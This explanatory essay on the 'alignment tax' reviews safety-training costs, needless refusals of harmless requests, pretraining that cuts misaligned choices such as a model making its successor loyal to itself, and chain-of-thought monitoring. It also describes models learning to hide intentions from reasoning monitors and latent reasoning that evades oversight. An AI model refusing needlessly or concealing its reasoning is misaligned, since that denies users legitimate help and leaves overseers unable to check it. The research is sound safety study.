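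In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied safety training to s1.1-32B, an open *reasoning model*, which is a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. They used two versions of a dataset that pairs 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. The refusals follow lengthy reasoning in SafeChain and the same brief thought every time in DirectRefusal. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA), then the percentage of 1,000 other harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

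| Stage | AIME | GPQA | MATH | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

SafeChain halved the harmful answers, with a tax of 63.4 − 56.3 = 7.1 points. DirectRefusal removed nearly all of them, but its tax was 30.9 points. That left the model worse at these tests than it had been before it learned to reason, so no company could sell it as a reasoning model.

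The smaller figure is less certain than it looks because the AIME test has only 30 problems. The fall from 40% to 30% means three fewer correct answers, and those three account for nearly half of the 7.1 points. The tax also varied a lot between models. On the science test, SafeChain lowered the score of a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, by only 1 point, though the model's harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. Another open model, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

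The safety training was also very crude. It took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, and nothing in the procedure protected the model's reasoning. The harm could be mild too, since one example that Huang and colleagues print is a request for a Spanish swear word. The performance loss they report is probably best read as a result of careless safety training, and a competent developer could avoid it.

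### Training steps that spare the reasoning

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and a step that makes the model safer may also make it reason worse. Suppose the best step for safety is 3 units east and 2 units south, while reasoning improves towards the north. Removing the southward part leaves a step of 3 units east, which still improves safety and, if small enough, no longer damages reasoning.

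Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use this idea with millions of directions instead of two. If s is the step for safety and r a step that improves reasoning, they replace s with

s − [min(0, s · r) / ‖r‖²] r.

The product s · r is negative only when the two steps conflict, so the formula leaves the step unchanged when they agree. In the example, s is (3, −2) and r is (0, 1), so s · r = −2 and the corrected step is (3, 0). Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a stricter version that removes any overlap with the directions important for general ability, whether that overlap would have helped or hurt. They point out that such conflicts are only one cause of the tax. Poorly chosen training data or a badly set refusal threshold can also lower a model's scores, and correcting the steps fixes neither.

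The SAVeR² method nearly removes the tax on average scores. The table shows its results for three sizes of an open reasoning model, with safety and general ability each scored out of 100.

| Weights | Safety, before and after | General ability, before and after | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.98 → 82.66 | 45.94 → 47.39 | −1.45 |
| 7 billion | 44.03 → 92.80 | 65.50 → 64.82 | 0.68 |
| 14 billion | 65.80 → 94.28 | 73.35 → 73.84 | −0.49 |

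On a version with 671 billion weights, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.63 to 85.29. These losses are much smaller than the 7 to 31 points lost in the earlier experiment. However, some individual scores changed more than the averages did. The model with 7 billion weights lost 6 points on one of the two programming tests, and small gains on other tests offset less than half of that loss.

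The table omits a larger part of the alignment tax, needless refusals, which a mathematics test cannot detect. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, and after safety training it refused 48%. Further training on such requests reduced this to 22%, while the safety score on two tests fell from 99 to 96. The requests are deliberately misleading, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be far lower, but customers notice a needless refusal at once.

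Other researchers have tried freezing, during safety training, the weights that matter most for reasoning, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that a slight loss remained even with the methods then available. Later results are better, but they still seem to show a slight loss.

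### Teaching alignment earlier

Developers can also try to shape a model's behaviour before safety training. Language models first learn from a huge amount of text (*pretraining*), including many stories and articles about AI systems that turn against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn this behaviour from such text. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI.

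They then gave each model situations with two possible actions. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text described AI systems facing similar choices and acting well, the rate fell to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. Removing text about AI lowered the rate on the first set of questions only from 45% to 31%.

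Most of the benefit remained after the training that turns such a model into a chat assistant. Even when the prompt also asked the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents.

The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when the documents were present throughout training, and to 0.47 when the researchers added them only near the end. The tax is therefore 2 to 4 points on a scale of 100 by the formula above. The score on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell by 11 points in the first case. Each model took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, which was too long for the researchers to repeat the runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

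The development tax is also small. The version with the least extra training added about 1 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) to the other 550 billion, or roughly 0.2%, not counting the work of generating the documents. Tice and colleagues designed the method for adoption, since they expect developers to use a safety technique only if it is easy to add and barely reduces performance. It is unclear whether the result would hold for the strongest models, which are far larger. Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well through days of independent work.

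### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces, so to solve a long problem it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This written working is called a *chain of thought*. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it gives developers an unusual opportunity to check for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warn that the opportunity is fragile and that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

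Developers did not have to give up performance to get readable reasoning. They trained models to reason in writing because it made the models much better at hard problems, and this also made the reasoning readable. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes this readability to "good fortune rather than inevitability". Like the palletising program in a factory, readable reasoning may last only until a better method appears.

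Outsiders have a stake in whether models' reasoning stays readable. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that had no part in designing the agents. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its system for checking written reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Readable reasoning protects third parties only if the developer also spends the resources needed to check it.

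A chain of thought is much weaker evidence than a program. A frozen program's code controls what the robot does next, but a model's written reasoning may justify an answer the weights had already determined, or leave out the calculation that mattered. Davies and Bearman note that in its own audits, Anthropic consistently finds some reasoning that does not match what the model did, though the trend is improving. The text can also drift from ordinary language. When OpenAI published some of its agents' reasoning in a report on misbehaviour, it printed plain-language translations beside the original.

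### What readable reasoning could cost

A *monitorability tax* is the performance a developer gives up, or the extra cost it accepts, so that people can still tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. For example, a developer may choose not to grade the written reasoning during training. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without changing its behaviour. A developer that wants the reasoning to reflect the model's intentions therefore has to give up an easy way of making it look better.

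Another way is to turn down a more efficient design. Researchers have built models that do some or all of their reasoning in *latent* form, as lists of numbers that pass from one step to the next without becoming words. These models don't have to write out every intermediate result, and Davies and Bearman expect that this could make them significantly more efficient and capable. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a design limits how much of the reasoning people can see, even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything.

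Leike's measure of extra computing works well for readable reasoning. For example, if a model with written reasoning needs 10 units of computing to reach a certain score and a latent design needs 8, the written version has a tax of 10/8 − 1, or 25%. If engineers improve the latent design until it needs 4 units, the tax rises to 150%, even though the written version has not changed. In the same way, Stockfish's hand-written evaluation fell behind as the neural network improved.

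Outsiders can't do this calculation for the leading commercial models. They would need two versions of the same model, one built to keep its reasoning in words and one free to reason in whatever form works best, and the amount of computing each needed to reach the same score. Developers have good commercial reasons not to publish this comparison, so the public debate is mostly about whether the tax is positive or negative, rather than how large it is.

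### The shift by late 2026

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, reported that the reasoning of leading models was still easy to follow in October 2025. A year later, all three leading American developers had reported difficulties with monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor it through its written reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models.

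Davies and Bearman found that none of the three is confirmed to have switched to latent reasoning. Press reports described GPT-6 Astra as a *looped* model, which sends its internal numbers through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so more of its reasoning could happen internally, between tokens. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports, and the model still writes a chain of thought.

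A model may also need to write out less of its reasoning as it becomes more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report.

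OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly reports that as models get better at predicting text, they can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

This makes the tax harder to avoid than if it depended only on the choice between two designs. A developer could refuse to build a looped model and still lose much of the readable reasoning, because pretraining aims to improve text prediction. Keeping the reasoning in words might then require limiting the model's general ability, a far larger sacrifice than using a somewhat less efficient architecture. However, a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down may still need to write during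 a task that takes days, so written reasoning could remain useful for the longest and probably most dangerous work.

### Disclosure instead of a binding promise

Developers have been more willing to report on readable reasoning than to guarantee it. Davies and Bearman propose five things each developer should disclose, including whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning, how legible it is and whether it matches what the model did. They examined the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five, but each of the five had been reported by at least one company, so full disclosure seems feasible. The companies use different tests, which makes it hard to say whose models are easiest to monitor.

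Outside evaluators also get some access. Companies in a pilot study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, shared the raw reasoning of internal models under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may provide such access when an assessment requires it. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share details of a model's architecture with evaluators when those details are highly relevant to a risk, but it also warned about leaks.

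Access stays limited partly because raw reasoning is informative enough that rivals could use it to train their own models, which makes it a trade secret. The text may also contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The developer can therefore read much more of the reasoning than its customers can. This keeps r low in the buyer's choice rule for the customer, who gets little direct benefit from a readable chain of thought and so has little reason to pay for one.

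### Safety commitments under competition

Davies and Bearman describe a coordination problem. Most leading developers appear to value readable reasoning, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that the others will do the same. Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure would give developers this assurance.

Whether disclosure would be enough depends on how much a developer gains by switching to hidden reasoning alone. Suppose readable reasoning is worth 3 to each of two developers because it helps them find faults, and a developer that switches loses that value. If switching first brings in new customers worth only 2, neither wants to go first. But a developer that stays readable after its rival has switched might lose 4, which is more than readability is worth to it, so it would follow. In this case each developer only needs to know that the other has not switched,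 which it can learn through disclosure. If switching first were worth 5, both would switch however much they disclosed, and only a binding rule or agreement could stop them.

GPT-6 Astra is a real example of a leading developer, OpenAI, accepting a known loss of readability in a product it sells. OpenAI's disclosure drew a lot of criticism, and a US senator, Chris Van Hollen, pressed its chief executive, Sam Altman, about the model, which the company had released anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be sufficient to preserve readable reasoning. One release cannot show how much pressure would be needed.

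OpenAI had already written the argument from competition into its safety policy. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires before releasing dangerous capabilities, the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

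The conditions make the clause less permissive than it appears, and an openly stated exception is better than a promise that a company quietly breaks. But rivals can see from the clause that OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on theirs. If several developers adopted similar clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their requirements, even if none had wanted to be the first to do so.

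The strongest evidence against the alignment tax argument is still that customers want some of what alignment provides, as the InstructGPT results suggest. Developers also keep training their models to refuse harmful requests, even though the measured tax is rarely zero. With careful methods, the tax is small enough to be hard to notice among the other differences between products, much as a small gap in safety hardly affects who wins a race between teams of very different skill.

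Customers are much less likely to protect readable reasoning. They can notice made-up information or a needless refusal, but they can't tell from a correct answer whether the reasoning behind it was readable. If a hidden plan harms somebody else, they may never find out.
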